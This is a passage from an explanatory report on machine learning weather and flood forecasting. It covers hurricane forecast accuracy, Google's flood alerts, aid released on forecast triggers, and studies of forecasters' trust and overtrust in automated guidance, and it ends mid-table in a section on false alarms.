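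The statement fits the older record better. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecast was about as good as the best consensus aids and better than any single model in the comparison, which excluded DeepMind's model because it had not been running long enough. The center's three-year comparison of consistency also excludes DeepMind's model, covering American, European and British physics-based models and two consensus aids, so it cannot show that the official forecast is steadier than DeepMind's.

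Hurricane Lowell passed close to Kauai in September 2026. DeepMind's track forecasts had a much smaller average error than the official ones, but they jumped around while the official forecast track moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. Both findings can be true, because a forecast that swings from one side of the right track to the other can have a small average error and still give officials no firm basis for a decision.

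Forecasters deliberately change their forecasts gradually, so when a model suddenly shifts, they wait to see whether the next runs agree. Local 10 says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy this way. Part of DeepMind's lead may therefore come from the center's choice to keep its forecast steady, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Comparing the official forecast with an average of several successive DeepMind runs would show whether forecasters add anything beyond smoothing.

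Hogsett's advice is still sound for a family deciding whether to leave, because the official forecast was nearly as accurate on the storm's track, at least as good on intensity over the whole season, and came with warnings and instructions. But the advice is out of date as a claim about which forecast best predicts a storm's path.

### What forecasters add

Forecasters appear to add most on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots, or 35 miles an hour, in a day. The center scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

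CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The flood agency in the earlier example, with 12 hits, 3 misses and 18 false alarms, would score 0.36 on this index. In both oceans, the official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 had a higher detection rate and index than the models in the comparison. But the comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly. It leaves out false alarms for storms that never did, so it favours forecasters who often predict rapid intensification.

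DeMaria's 2025 figures suggest dividing the work between the model and forecasters by lead time. DeepMind's ensemble was the best of the probability models for rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter lead times. At those lead times, forecasters can use aircraft and satellite measurements of the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not examine the way a specialist does.

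People also decide where to collect the measurements. In September 2025, the storm that became Imelda was so close to Hurricane Humberto that the two might have affected each other's paths, and the models' forecasts split into two groups. To give the models better data, the center sent a research jet around two storms on the same flight for the first time. The center's early forecasts still put Imelda closer to the US coast than it came.

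Forecasters have to explain a storm's dangers beyond its track and top wind speed. The day before Melissa reached Jamaica, it was still uncertain whether the hurricane would arrive as a Category 4 or a Category 5. The National Hurricane Center told readers that this made no practical difference, because winds in either category cause catastrophic damage. The scores don't measure the value of that explanation, though it may have mattered more to people in Jamaica than a wind forecast that was a few knots more accurate.

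### What the records do not measure

The annual review contains little about the probabilities that machine learning ensembles provide. It scores the average of the forecasts in DeepMind's ensemble but not the ensemble's calibration. Its main calibration check covers the forecasters' own probabilities that a tropical cyclone will form. In 2025, their probabilities for the next two days were generally well calibrated, but those for the next week were often too low, especially in the eastern Pacific, where storms formed more often than forecast at most probabilities between 10% and 80%.

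The center's staff set the width of the cone on its maps from past errors, not from an ensemble. Each year they size it to contain two-thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years. The cone is therefore equally wide whether the tracks in DeepMind's ensemble are close together or spread across the Gulf. Local 10 reports that Google and NOAA are testing the 1,000-member ensemble as a source of wind probabilities, a use that would make its calibration directly relevant to warnings.

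Like the test by Chalumeau and colleagues, the track and intensity scores leave out predicted cyclones that never formed. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. eNCA reports that DeepMind's model forecast a week in advance that Isaias could form, but the annual scores do not show how often the model predicted storms that never formed.

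The scores do not cover the rain and flooding that a storm causes. Melissa killed almost as many people in Haiti, where it never made landfall, as in Jamaica. A nearly perfect track forecast is little evidence of how well people in Haiti were warned of the danger they faced. The scores also do not measure whether a warning reached people or whether they acted on it.

The forecasters' contribution is also becoming harder to separate from the model's. Forecasters saw DeepMind's predictions before issuing their own, so the model partly influenced the official record for 2025. Some consensus aids now include the model too, so they are no longer independent benchmarks. The center could get a cleaner comparison by having some forecasters write practice forecasts without the model, though it may not have the staff to do this during a busy season.

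### Practice at other weather services

Britain's Met Office is more cautious. Its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* states that its operational output uses no models based solely on AI, although it has long used machine learning elsewhere in forecasting. The Met Office is developing a machine learning model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute, and expects to blend such models with physics-based ones, partly because machine learning models may struggle with rare or extreme events.

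The European centre put its first machine learning model into service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based system, according to *The weather and climate science AI revolution isn't revolutionary*. Rabier and Brown write that machine learning at the centre regularly outperforms physics-based methods on many measures. The centre supplies forecasts to national weather services, which decide on public warnings themselves, so its machine learning forecasts can influence a warning in a country whose own service has not adopted such a model.

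NOAA has built machine learning versions of its global models and estimates that one of them uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version. After promising early results, the hurricane center has been evaluating the ensemble version during the 2026 season. ECOticias reports that the first version of one of NOAA's models had a familiar weakness, in that it improved cyclone track forecasts but was poorer at forecasting intensity.

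None of these services lets a machine learning model issue a warning by itself. The hurricane center has the most direct link between model and warning, because DeepMind's forecasts now enter some of the blends its forecasters start from. A forecaster still has to approve the result, but her review is a weaker safeguard if she has only a few hours and all her forecasting aids draw on the same model.

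## Field use: flood alerts and aid released on a forecast

Outside the large weather services, most people who see a machine learning flood forecast see Google's. Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, reports that forecasts on the company's Flood Hub website cover 150 countries and more than 2 billion people. The forecasts also appear in Google Search, and organisations can feed them into their own software. Far fewer than 2 billion people will have seen one of these forecasts or acted on it.

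A field study can test the forecast, the delivery of the alert or the help that follows. Few studies test more than one of these, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

### Dublin's pilot

In November 2026, Dublin City Council and the infrastructure company EMR presented a pilot system that could warn of major floods 13 to 21 hours ahead (Costa, 2026, *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*). The system uses ten years of data and combines river levels, rainfall patterns and forecasts from Met Éireann, the national weather service. South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide* adds that the warnings will go to council staff and homeowners, and that the environment minister, Darragh O'Brien, sees real promise in the system. The report gives no detection rate or false alarm ratio.

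Ten years is a short record for learning about major floods, because a river has only about an 18% chance of a 50-year flood in that time. In March, a neighbouring authority, South Dublin County Council (2026), answered a councillor's request for a similar system by warning of "considerable challenges", including the varying sizes of the catchments.

Dubliners will also have a second source of flood forecasts. *New flood forecast service launched by Met Éireann* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that on 2 December Met Éireann launched a public service with colour-coded maps of possible flood levels over the next three days. The council and Met Éireann will need to agree on what residents should do when the two forecasts differ.

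### Getting the alert to people

The best evidence on delivering alerts comes from Bihar, a flood-prone state in northern India. Google sends flood alerts to Android phones there, but in a 2019 survey of flood-affected villages, only about one person in five used a smartphone. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019) describes a trial in 319 panchayats, local governments that each cover two to five villages. In 160 of them, chosen at random, trained volunteers pass on Google's alerts by loudspeaker, phone call, text message and door-to-door visits. The other 159 get only the alerts Google sends to Android phones.

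A survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season found that those in villages with volunteers had received nearly four times as many alerts as the others, an average of 2.37 more. They were 27% more likely to have received any alert and 46.5% more likely to have received one before the water arrived, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households in the volunteer villages were also 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood. It gives no such figure for households near the river, so the effect across all the villages may be smaller.

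Google's forecasts were partly machine learned by then, but the trial cannot show how accurate they were, because both groups depended on the same system. Households with volunteers were nonetheless 57% more likely to say they had received highly accurate alerts. Some of that increase reflects the larger number who received any alert. The rest suggests that people judge a forecast partly by who brings it and whether it comes in time. Jagnani and Pande plan to follow about 6,000 households over several seasons, and the final results are still to come.

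### How a forecast releases money

An alert is of limited use to a family that cannot afford to act on it. Relief organisations have usually paid people two or three months after a flood, once they have found out who was affected and raised the money. In anticipatory action, they agree in advance to release aid when a forecast crosses a threshold. Each plan has a trigger, a list of agreed activities and money set aside to pay for them. By November 2025, the United Nations' emergency fund, CERF, had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries (CERF, 2025).

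Two flood triggers, as Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, describe them, work in stages.

| | Nepal, Karnali river | Bangladesh, Jamuna river |
|---|---|---|
| **Readiness** | 70% chance of a two-year flow, up to 7 days ahead | Over 50% chance of a five-year flow for three days in a row, up to 15 days ahead |
| **Action** | An alert from the national service, plus either a 70% chance of a two-year flow within 3 days or a river height above the government's trigger level | A national forecast of a river level 85 cm above the trigger level, plus a steady or rising flow for three days |

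The *indicator* is the river's flow or height at a particular place. Both countries take their flow forecasts from GloFAS, the physics-based system that Google's model outperformed in the tests described earlier. The *threshold* combines a flood size with a probability. The *lead time* differs between the stages because the early forecast is less certain. In Bangladesh, readiness comes about ten days before the flood peak and action about five, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). At the first stage, CERF approves the *money* and sends part of it, which agencies can spend on warnings and supplies. The agencies wait until the second stage to pay households, which they have already registered.

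People can still stop a release of aid money, though mostly indirectly. Nepal's rule requires an alert from the national hydrology department, so the department can block payment by not issuing one. In Nigeria in 2025, the government's water and weather agencies confirmed the forecast before the money was released (Anticipation Hub, 2025). Such a check can catch a bad forecast, but it can also bring back the arguments and delays that the agreed rule was meant to remove. An official who fears blame for a false alarm also has a reason to wait.

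Some plans use measurements instead of forecasts. Niger's trigger is a measured river level, and agencies there acted in August 2025 when the river at Niamey reached 584 cm, above the 580 cm benchmark, according to the World Food Programme (2025), the UN's food aid agency. Waiting for a measurement removes the risk of acting on a false forecast but leaves agencies less time to act.

### A release that no flood follows

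Suppose a river's two-year flow is 5,000 cubic metres per second, and an agency using Nepal's rule has registered 10,000 households to receive $115 each. On Monday, 36 of 50 ensemble members forecast a flow above 5,000 within three days, a 72% chance. The national service issues an alert, and the agency pays out $1.15 million. On Thursday the river peaks at 4,600 and stays within its banks.

If the forecast is calibrated, this will happen after 28 of every 100 such releases. Poor households will still spend the money on food, debts or repairs, so it is not wasted. But the agency loses the chance to give it to people in a real flood.

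The cost-loss rule needs a small change to cover this case. Let a dollar paid *after* a flood do one unit of good. Let a dollar paid before a flood do b units, and a dollar paid early when no flood comes do n units. If the agency could otherwise keep the money for the next flood, paying early does more good on average when

p × b + (1 − p) × n > 1, or p > (1 − n)/(b − n).

With invented values of 1.5 for b and 0.6 for n, the threshold is 44%. If the aid were useless without a flood (n = 0), the threshold would be 67%. Relief triggers of 50% to 70% therefore make sense, even though a flood agency may be right to warn at 5%. An agency that doesn't warn leaves the town unprotected, while a relief organisation that waits can still help later.

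To use the formula, the organisation needs to know whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and how much more effective aid is when it is released early. The published tests of Google's river model did not check its probabilities. Several field trials have tried to measure the benefit of early aid.

### What early cash achieved

| | Machine learning forecast? | Early payment | Comparison group | Sample |
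|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nepal, 2022** | No | $115, from two days after the peak | Same cash about six weeks after the peak | 2,212 households, 138 villages |
| **Adamawa, Nigeria, 2022** | No | $400, late July | Same cash in November | 1,450 households, 6 communities |
| **Bangladesh, 2024** | No | $41, two days before the peak | Same cash one or two months after the peak | 4,721 households, 300 villages |
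| **Kogi, Nigeria, 2024** | Yes | $105, 15 to 53 days before the peak for most | None | About 4,600 people paid |

Researchers assigned the early payments at random in the first three cases. The only programme that used a machine learning forecast was also the only one without a comparison group.

Christian and colleagues ran the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh. In the weeks before the later groups were paid, households that received cash early scored 2.4% higher on a food consumption index and relied 6.8% less on measures such as skipping meals. The food consumption result is statistically weak, and in Bangladesh alone it could be due to chance. Early recipients also scored better on depression and life satisfaction. Most of these differences disappeared once everyone had been paid. In Bangladesh, households paid early still ate better six weeks later than households that had received nothing,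 so the benefit had lasted at least that long.

These trials are good evidence for paying people sooner, but weaker evidence for paying on a forecast, because the cash in Nepal arrived after the flood peak and still helped. A payment triggered by a measured river level might have helped as much there. Christian and colleagues also chose recipients in both groups before the flood, and state that the trials do not assess the cost of paying the wrong people. The World Food Programme accepts that helping before an event can make targeting less accurate.

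*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, an earlier study in Bangladesh, comes closer to measuring the value of preparation. It compares households that received cash before the 2020 floods with similar households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating, 12% more likely to evacuate and 17% more likely to evacuate their livestock. The trigger for the payments used local and global flood models, according to the Center for Global Development. Because the comparison households received no transfer, the study can't separate the effect of paying early from the effect of the cash itself.

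In the Adamawa trial, both groups received $400. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that early recipients took more precautions, such as harvesting early and stockpiling food, and were less likely to cut meals or sell livestock. By December, there was no significant difference between the groups in food security or well-being. These results are hard to interpret because, according to the organisation's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the later payment came about two months behind schedule. The delay left the comparison group without help for longer than intended, which could exaggerate the advantage of early cash. It also meant that this group had only recently been paid when the researchers asked about food, which could hide an advantage.

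The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024) presents the Adamawa payments as a success for AI because it wrongly describes GloFAS, one of the forecast sources, as an AI model. The International Rescue Committee planned to add Flood Hub only later.

### Cash on a machine learning forecast

The Kogi programme used Google's forecasts. The charity GiveDirectly explains in *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) that a partner, JBA Global Resilience, turned the forecasts into flood maps. A payment was due when the maps showed water over 20% of a community's area. Staff compared the forecasts daily with residents' reports of the river, which caught some early flooding that the forecasts might have missed.

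GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October 2024, and the flood peaked on 21 October. Flood Hub forecasts only seven days ahead, so the forecasts that released this money cannot have predicted the peak. The triggers must have responded to earlier, smaller rises in the river. The money came well before the peak partly because the flood season was long. An organisation would not have the same chance to pay early on a river that rises and falls within a week. Another 1,400 people got their cash three days after the peak because GiveDirectly had paused payments in two wards to check identities.

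Recipients used the first payment to build rafts for their crops and move children to higher ground. GiveDirectly also reports that the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7% and that weekly income more than doubled. Hunt presents the same income figure and a 90% drop in food insecurity as effects of the early cash. These figures are not good evidence that the early cash caused the improvements, because there was no comparison group, recipients got a second payment of $210 after the flood, and food and income would probably have improved anyway as the water went down.

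A larger release followed in Adamawa in September 2025, under a national plan whose thresholds use both GloFAS and Flood Hub. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) reports that $7 million was released and that cash reached people within 72 hours. It is unclear how much Flood Hub's machine learning forecast mattered, because World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) cites only a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days. Neither document compares that forecast with the actual flow.

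The Xylom reported that GiveDirectly planned a randomised trial for 2026 in northern Bangladesh, covering more than 100,000 families in an area where Flood Hub issues forecasts. If the trial uses those forecasts to time payments, it could provide the comparison that Kogi lacked.

### Who can check the forecast

Google has published the code for its model, so a national service can retrain the model on its own data without sharing that data. If the country has good river records, the service can also test the model. Nearing and Cohen report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the Czech weather and water service found the forecasts comparable in quality to those from its own locally tuned models. But the Czech service had the gauges, the staff and an existing model to compare with. A service with few gauges can download the code but cannot test the model this way.

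In such places, the organisations that use the forecasts do most of the checking. GiveDirectly confirmed from satellite images, surveys and a UN report that all 53 communities it had targeted were flooded. But the charity had picked some of the most flood-prone places in the state, and flooding was bad that year, so almost any trigger would have scored well. GiveDirectly also claims greater precision than GloFAS but gives no figures for either.

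Google's funding also complicates independent checks of its forecasts. Its charitable arm, Google.org, has funded early cash programmes by GiveDirectly and the International Rescue Committee in Nigeria, including the Adamawa trial. Outside researchers helped run that trial, and its brief openly reports the null results, but few of the people who know most about how these forecasts perform in the field are independent of the company.

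The largest gap is in data on missed floods. After a release, staff visit the communities that were paid, but they have much less reason to visit places where the forecast did not trigger a payment. Using the categories in the flood agency's table, they can count hits and false alarms but not misses. An organisation could fill this gap cheaply by saving every forecast for every community it has registered and asking one resident in each to record whether it flooded, even if no one there was paid.

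## Studies of forecasters: trust, distrust and overtrust

Forecasters usually decide whether to follow, adjust or ignore a machine learning forecast before it reaches the public. Warnings can be worse if forecasters ignore a good model or never question a flawed one. Researchers have mostly studied these choices by asking forecasters for their views. A few trials have recorded what forecasters do, but very little evidence comes from live warnings.

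### How overtrust does harm

A forecaster who relies on a system more than its record justifies may accept wrong guidance, such as a 10% chance of hail from a storm that her radar shows growing quickly. She may also overlook a storm because the system did not flag it. Over several years, she may lose the skill to forecast without the system through lack of practice.

Suppose 100 dangerous storms occur in a season. An automated system flags 80 of them, and a forecaster working alone would also spot 80. If their errors are independent and she issues a warning whenever either of them detects danger, together they miss only about four storms (20% × 20%), but they also raise more false alarms. If she accepts every flag and doesn't look for other storms, they miss 20. If she examines only the flagged storms and wrongly dismisses a fifth of them, they miss 36, compared with the 20 either would miss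 alone. If her skill declines and she can spot only 60 of the 100 storms by herself, the first arrangement misses about eight storms instead of four.

The worry about lost skill is older than machine learning. In 1977, Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service used the phrase "meteorological cancer" for forecasters' growing habit of passing on computer output instead of practising meteorology. Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, cite Snellman for a more hopeful idea, that people and automation should share the work. None of the studies below tracked forecasters' unaided skill over time, so they do not show whether relying on computer output erodes it.

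### What makes guidance seem trustworthy

*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different office, conducted between October 2021 and May 2022. Nine examined a new machine learning product that predicts storm type (whether thunderstorms will rotate, form a line or stay disorganised). The other seven examined one that predicts the probability of hail at least an inch across. Neither product was in operational use.

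Each forecaster saw a short introduction and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The forecaster then read six more pieces of information, said whether each one raised or lowered the product's trustworthiness, and rated it again. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

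| Information about the product | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores on past events** | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| **Machine learning technique** | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| **Training** | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| **Developers** | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| **Interactive display (storm type only)** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Input variables (hail only)** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only)** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
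| **Use with a second weather model (storm type only)** | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last row is the most revealing. The developers trained the storm-type product on output from one physics-based model and then applied it to output from another. A machine learning model can fail on data unlike its training data, so this is a good reason for caution, but only two of the nine forecasters marked the product down for it. Four marked it up, some of them because the predicted storms appeared in sensible places.

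These results show what leads forecasters to rate a product more highly, but not whether the higher rating is justified. Nobody reviewed a poor product for comparison, so equally polished slides about a bad model might have raised the ratings just as much. The interviews also recorded opinions, and Cains and colleagues call for further work on whether forecasters act as they say they would.

The forecasters did not treat a high rating as a decision to use the product. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Another said one or two uses would not be enough. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops in stages, as forecasters first look at a product, then study it outside their shifts, and then watch it during real weather.

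This gradual process offers some protection against overtrust, but one forecaster said that knowing what goes into a model matters less once they trust it. Relying on that trust is a reasonable way to save time during a storm, but developers often retrain or replace their models, and the new version may not warrant the trust forecasters placed in the old one.

### Hopes and worries about machine learning

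Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, asked 29 forecasters broader questions. Sixteen were the same people, in the same interviews, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The other 13 discussed a coastal fog product between December 2022 and July 2023.

None of the 29 forecasters opposed the use of machine learning. The interviewers described the product's technique to 12 of them without calling it machine learning until the end. None of the 12 thought less of the product after hearing the label, and some became more enthusiastic. One admitted that they would probably assume a machine learning product was better because it seemed "newer, better, shinier", but added that this was probably the wrong way to think. Wirz and colleagues warn that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front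 of the researchers.

The forecasters' worries included missed extremes, opaque models, forecasts that jump from run to run, and the loss of their own jobs. Some also feared overreliance. A forecaster who had used machine learning in a master's degree said "it's really easy for those tools to become trusted" and for people to then apply them to situations the tools were never trained for. The tests on record-breaking weather and strong hurricanes suggest that this worry is justified.

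Several forecasters also believed that a machine learning product keeps learning from its mistakes, but most such models stay the same until their developers retrain them. A forecaster who sees a model miss a hailstorm and assumes it has learned from the miss will trust it too much the next time.

Both sets of interviews ended almost two years before hurricane forecasters began using global machine learning models for live storms, although a few of the later interviewees had used smaller machine learning products at work. More recent studies only partly cover the period since then. Martin and Lin (2026), in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, interviewed 18 US meteorologists in 2025 and 2026. Only four of them worked or had worked for NOAA or its weather service, and the study is mainly about data and models. Many of the 18 compared trusting the new models to trusting earlier innovations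 such as satellite sensors. One wanted an independent laboratory to test both.

In Germany, forecasters compared the national weather service's machine learning model with other models almost daily before it went into operation, according to *AICON* (2026). The service wanted them to learn how the model behaved and to build trust in it. They judged its rain forecasts to be as good as those of the physics-based model, though it underestimated the heaviest rain in a few extreme cases, as other models did. The paper gives no figures for these judgements or for how often forecasters followed the model. We would learn more from repeating the American interviews with people who now use such models every day, but nobody appears to have done so.

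### What forecasters did with automated probabilities

NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed lets forecasters try experimental tools on real storms without issuing public warnings. Karstens and colleagues ran trials there each spring from 2014 to 2017, in which 27 forecasters filled 30 places. They worked on live storms and on past storms replayed as if they were live. From 2015, an automated system drew an outline around each storm and suggested a probability of severe weather. Forecasters could accept the suggestion, change parts of it or start from scratch, and the software logged their choices.

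In 2015, forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts entirely by hand. In 2016, they left the storm's outline to the automated system in more than 80% of forecasts, and in 2017 that was still the most common choice. The automated system had changed little, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain such a large change. Karstens and colleagues attribute it mainly to changes in the tools. Some of the apparent reliance in 2016 was unintended, because the software failed to save outlines that forecasters had redrawn. If an agency counts how often its staff accept a model's output, the count may partly reflect how hard the software makes it to change that output.

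Forecasters were much less willing to accept the suggested probabilities and usually entered their own. They left the suggestions unchanged about 5% of the time in 2016. This rose to about 30% in 2017, after the researchers added predictions of how each storm's probability would change over the next hour or so. Forecasters could also tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. When the system suggested far too many possible tornadoes in 2015, they deleted them and asked to keep drawing tornado areas by hand.

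These findings suggest that forecasters don't simply accept whatever a computer gives them. But the trials did not measure whether the changes made the forecasts better, so an override could have been a useful correction or a mistake made out of stubbornness. In the 2014 trial, the automated probabilities had the potential to be better calibrated and to cover less area with false alarms, but the human forecasts did better on other measures.

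Forecasters tended to leave weaker storms to the automated system and handle the dangerous ones themselves. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a storm that the system underestimates may get the least human attention. In the 2015 trial, forecasters could also use a slider to hide storms with low probabilities, which reduced clutter but meant they could not correct the probabilities they had hidden (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016, *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed*).

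A trial in May and June 2022 came closer to testing whether guidance helps. In *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned participants to two groups each day. Both groups had an experimental physics-based ensemble, and one also had machine learning probabilities based on it. Each group contained two weather service forecasters and four to six other people, many of them researchers. Participants drew maps of the chance of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind for one-hour periods later that afternoon.

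The group with the machine learning guidance produced better forecasts for all three hazards on several measures, so its members did not ignore it. Their confidence did not differ significantly from the other group's. They also reported looking at more products, although the researchers had expected the guidance to save time.

As in a forecast office, the storms in this trial were real, nobody knew the outcome, and participants had other sources to check. However, they had volunteered for a week of trying new tools, and only an honour system kept the comparison group from looking at the machine learning products. The trial also compared only average performance. To measure overtrust, the researchers would have had to check whether people with the guidance did worse than the comparison group on the storms for which the guidance was badly wrong.

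### The robot in a staged fire

The best-known experiment on overtrust in emergencies involved a robot instead of a forecast. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants, including those who had just seen the robot make mistakes, followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

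The researchers had not expected this. According to CBS News, they suggested that people saw the robot as an authority and were more likely to trust it under stress. In earlier simulations without an emergency, people had been less willing to trust a faulty robot. Wagner, one of the researchers, still held in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots in ways that could put them at risk.

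The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes follow a system minutes after seeing it fail, but it is weak evidence about forecasters. The volunteers were not trained in evacuation, had one source of advice and had to decide within moments. A hurricane forecaster has years of training, several models to compare and usually hours to decide, and learns every few days how each model did. The volunteers were more like a county official who gets a single automated flood alert at night and has no hydrologist to call. Tornado and flash flood forecasters fall in between, since they know the subject well but may have only minutes to decide.

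### Ignoring a better model

Forecasters can also rely on a model too little. They have some reason to be wary, because earlier automated tools often produced false detections. Karstens and colleagues list these errors among the causes of forecasters' distrust, along with competition between people and machines and concern that colleagues would use the tools instead of doing their own analysis.

In the 2024 testbed, participants rated seven-day forecasts from three machine learning models and the physics-based GFS. McGovern reports in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* that they rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the highest-rated machine learning model, best on four. The two models' average ratings were statistically similar. But participants preferred the GFS more often than it had better objective scores, probably because its maps contained more realistic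 detail.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that good overall scores are not enough to win forecasters' trust, and that forecasters also value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns. But plausible output can be wrong. When researchers trained a model on data without strong hurricanes, its forecast for Hurricane Lee looked like an ordinary moderate storm. A blurred map may also be more accurate on average than a detailed one. Forecasters have better reason to dislike blurred maps when predicting extremes, because the averaging that smooths the maps also tends to weaken the worst weather.

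Forecasters do not seem to hold machine learning to a special standard. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025), in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, surveyed people at the 2021 testbed and found few differences between how they judged machine learning products and other products. The 133 participants included researchers and students as well as forecasters, and people who attend a testbed are likely to be open to new tools.

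Distrusting a good model can do as much harm as relying too much on a bad one. If forecasters disregard a model that correctly shifts a hurricane's landfall to another county, and make the same change a day later, that county's residents lose a day of preparation. The National Hurricane Center's track errors in 2025 were larger than those of DeepMind's model, but this is not clear evidence of distrust, since its forecasters often cited the model and deliberately avoid abrupt changes between forecasts.

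### Whether explanations improve reliance

Many researchers hope that forecasters will rely on a model more sensibly if they can see why it produced a particular forecast. Forecasters often ask for such explanations. One told Wirz and colleagues that good scores were useful but that people also need "a peek under the hood". But forecasters and developers may mean different things by an explanation. *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports early results from more than 25 interviews. Forecasters talked about their own experience with a product and whether they could use it to brief emergency managers, while the research literature concentrated on technical features of the model.

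The 2022 testbed trial included graphics that explained the guidance. A participant could click on a storm and see five of the factors behind its probability, such as the strength of its rotation, and how each compared with its value in past storms that had produced severe weather. Participants said the graphics helped them understand the guidance but added to their workload. The trial cannot show whether the graphics improved anyone's forecasts, because the same group received both the guidance and the graphics.

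An explanation can raise trust without improving judgement. Suppose that guidance is right for 80 storms and wrong for 20. Without explanations, forecasters accept it for 60 of the 80 and reject it for 10 of the 20, which makes 70 good decisions. With explanations, they find it more convincing and accept it for 72 of the 80, but reject it for only 4 of the 20. They now make 76 good decisions instead of 70, but they also follow wrong guidance 16 times instead of 10. If those cases include the most dangerous storms, the explanations have made the public less safe.

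One interview hints at how this could happen. A forecaster told Cains and colleagues that knowing how a product combined its inputs would save time, because there would be no need to check the other variables separately. But if the product is wrong, that separate check may be the only way to discover the error.

None of these studies tested whether explanations help forecasters reject wrong guidance. Karstens and colleagues only hypothesize that showing a system's reasoning would increase trust and help forecasters judge when to step in. A fair test would give explanations to half the forecasters and compare how often each group follows the guidance when it is right and when it is wrong. For now, an agency has better reason to show its staff a model's record of failures than to rely on a diagram of its reasoning to keep them alert.

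### Overtrust in live warning work

There is very little direct evidence of overtrust in live warning work. None of these studies documents a forecaster who issued a wrong public warning, or failed to issue a necessary one, because they trusted a machine learning model too much. The reasons for concern are forecasters' own worries, experiments in other settings and the known weaknesses of the models.

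This may mean that overtrust is rare among forecasters, who are used to models being wrong, or that nobody has looked for it in the right way. An office normally keeps the warning and the model's output, but no record of what the forecaster would have done without the model. If the warning and the output were both wrong, she may have followed the model or made the same mistake independently.

Agencies could find out more at modest cost. On a sample of shifts, forecasters could write down their own estimate before opening the machine learning guidance, which would show how much the guidance changed their estimate and whether the change was in the right direction. Training exercises could also replay past storms, as the testbed did, with errors added to some of the guidance. This would show which errors forecasters catch, without exposing anyone to a false forecast during a real storm.

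## Experiments with the public: false alarms and stated uncertainty

Roulston and Smith had to assume how false alarms affect people's response to the next warning. Experimenters can measure this effect because they decide how many false alarms each participant sees. They can also give two groups the same forecast in different words. A limitation of these experiments is that the participants are not in danger.

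### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry-wolf effect with a game about icy roads. Psychology students at the University of Washington played a manager responsible for keeping a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

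The dollars were virtual and came from a monthly budget of $35,000, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account of the experiment. Players earned course credit, plus $3 in real money if they finished with at least the balance they would have had by following the advice they received. Each further $5,000 in virtual money earned them another real dollar.

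The advice came from a computer aid that recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. The researchers varied the threshold between groups, so some groups got more false alarms than others. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Threshold for advising salt | Recommendations | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
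| **10%** | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
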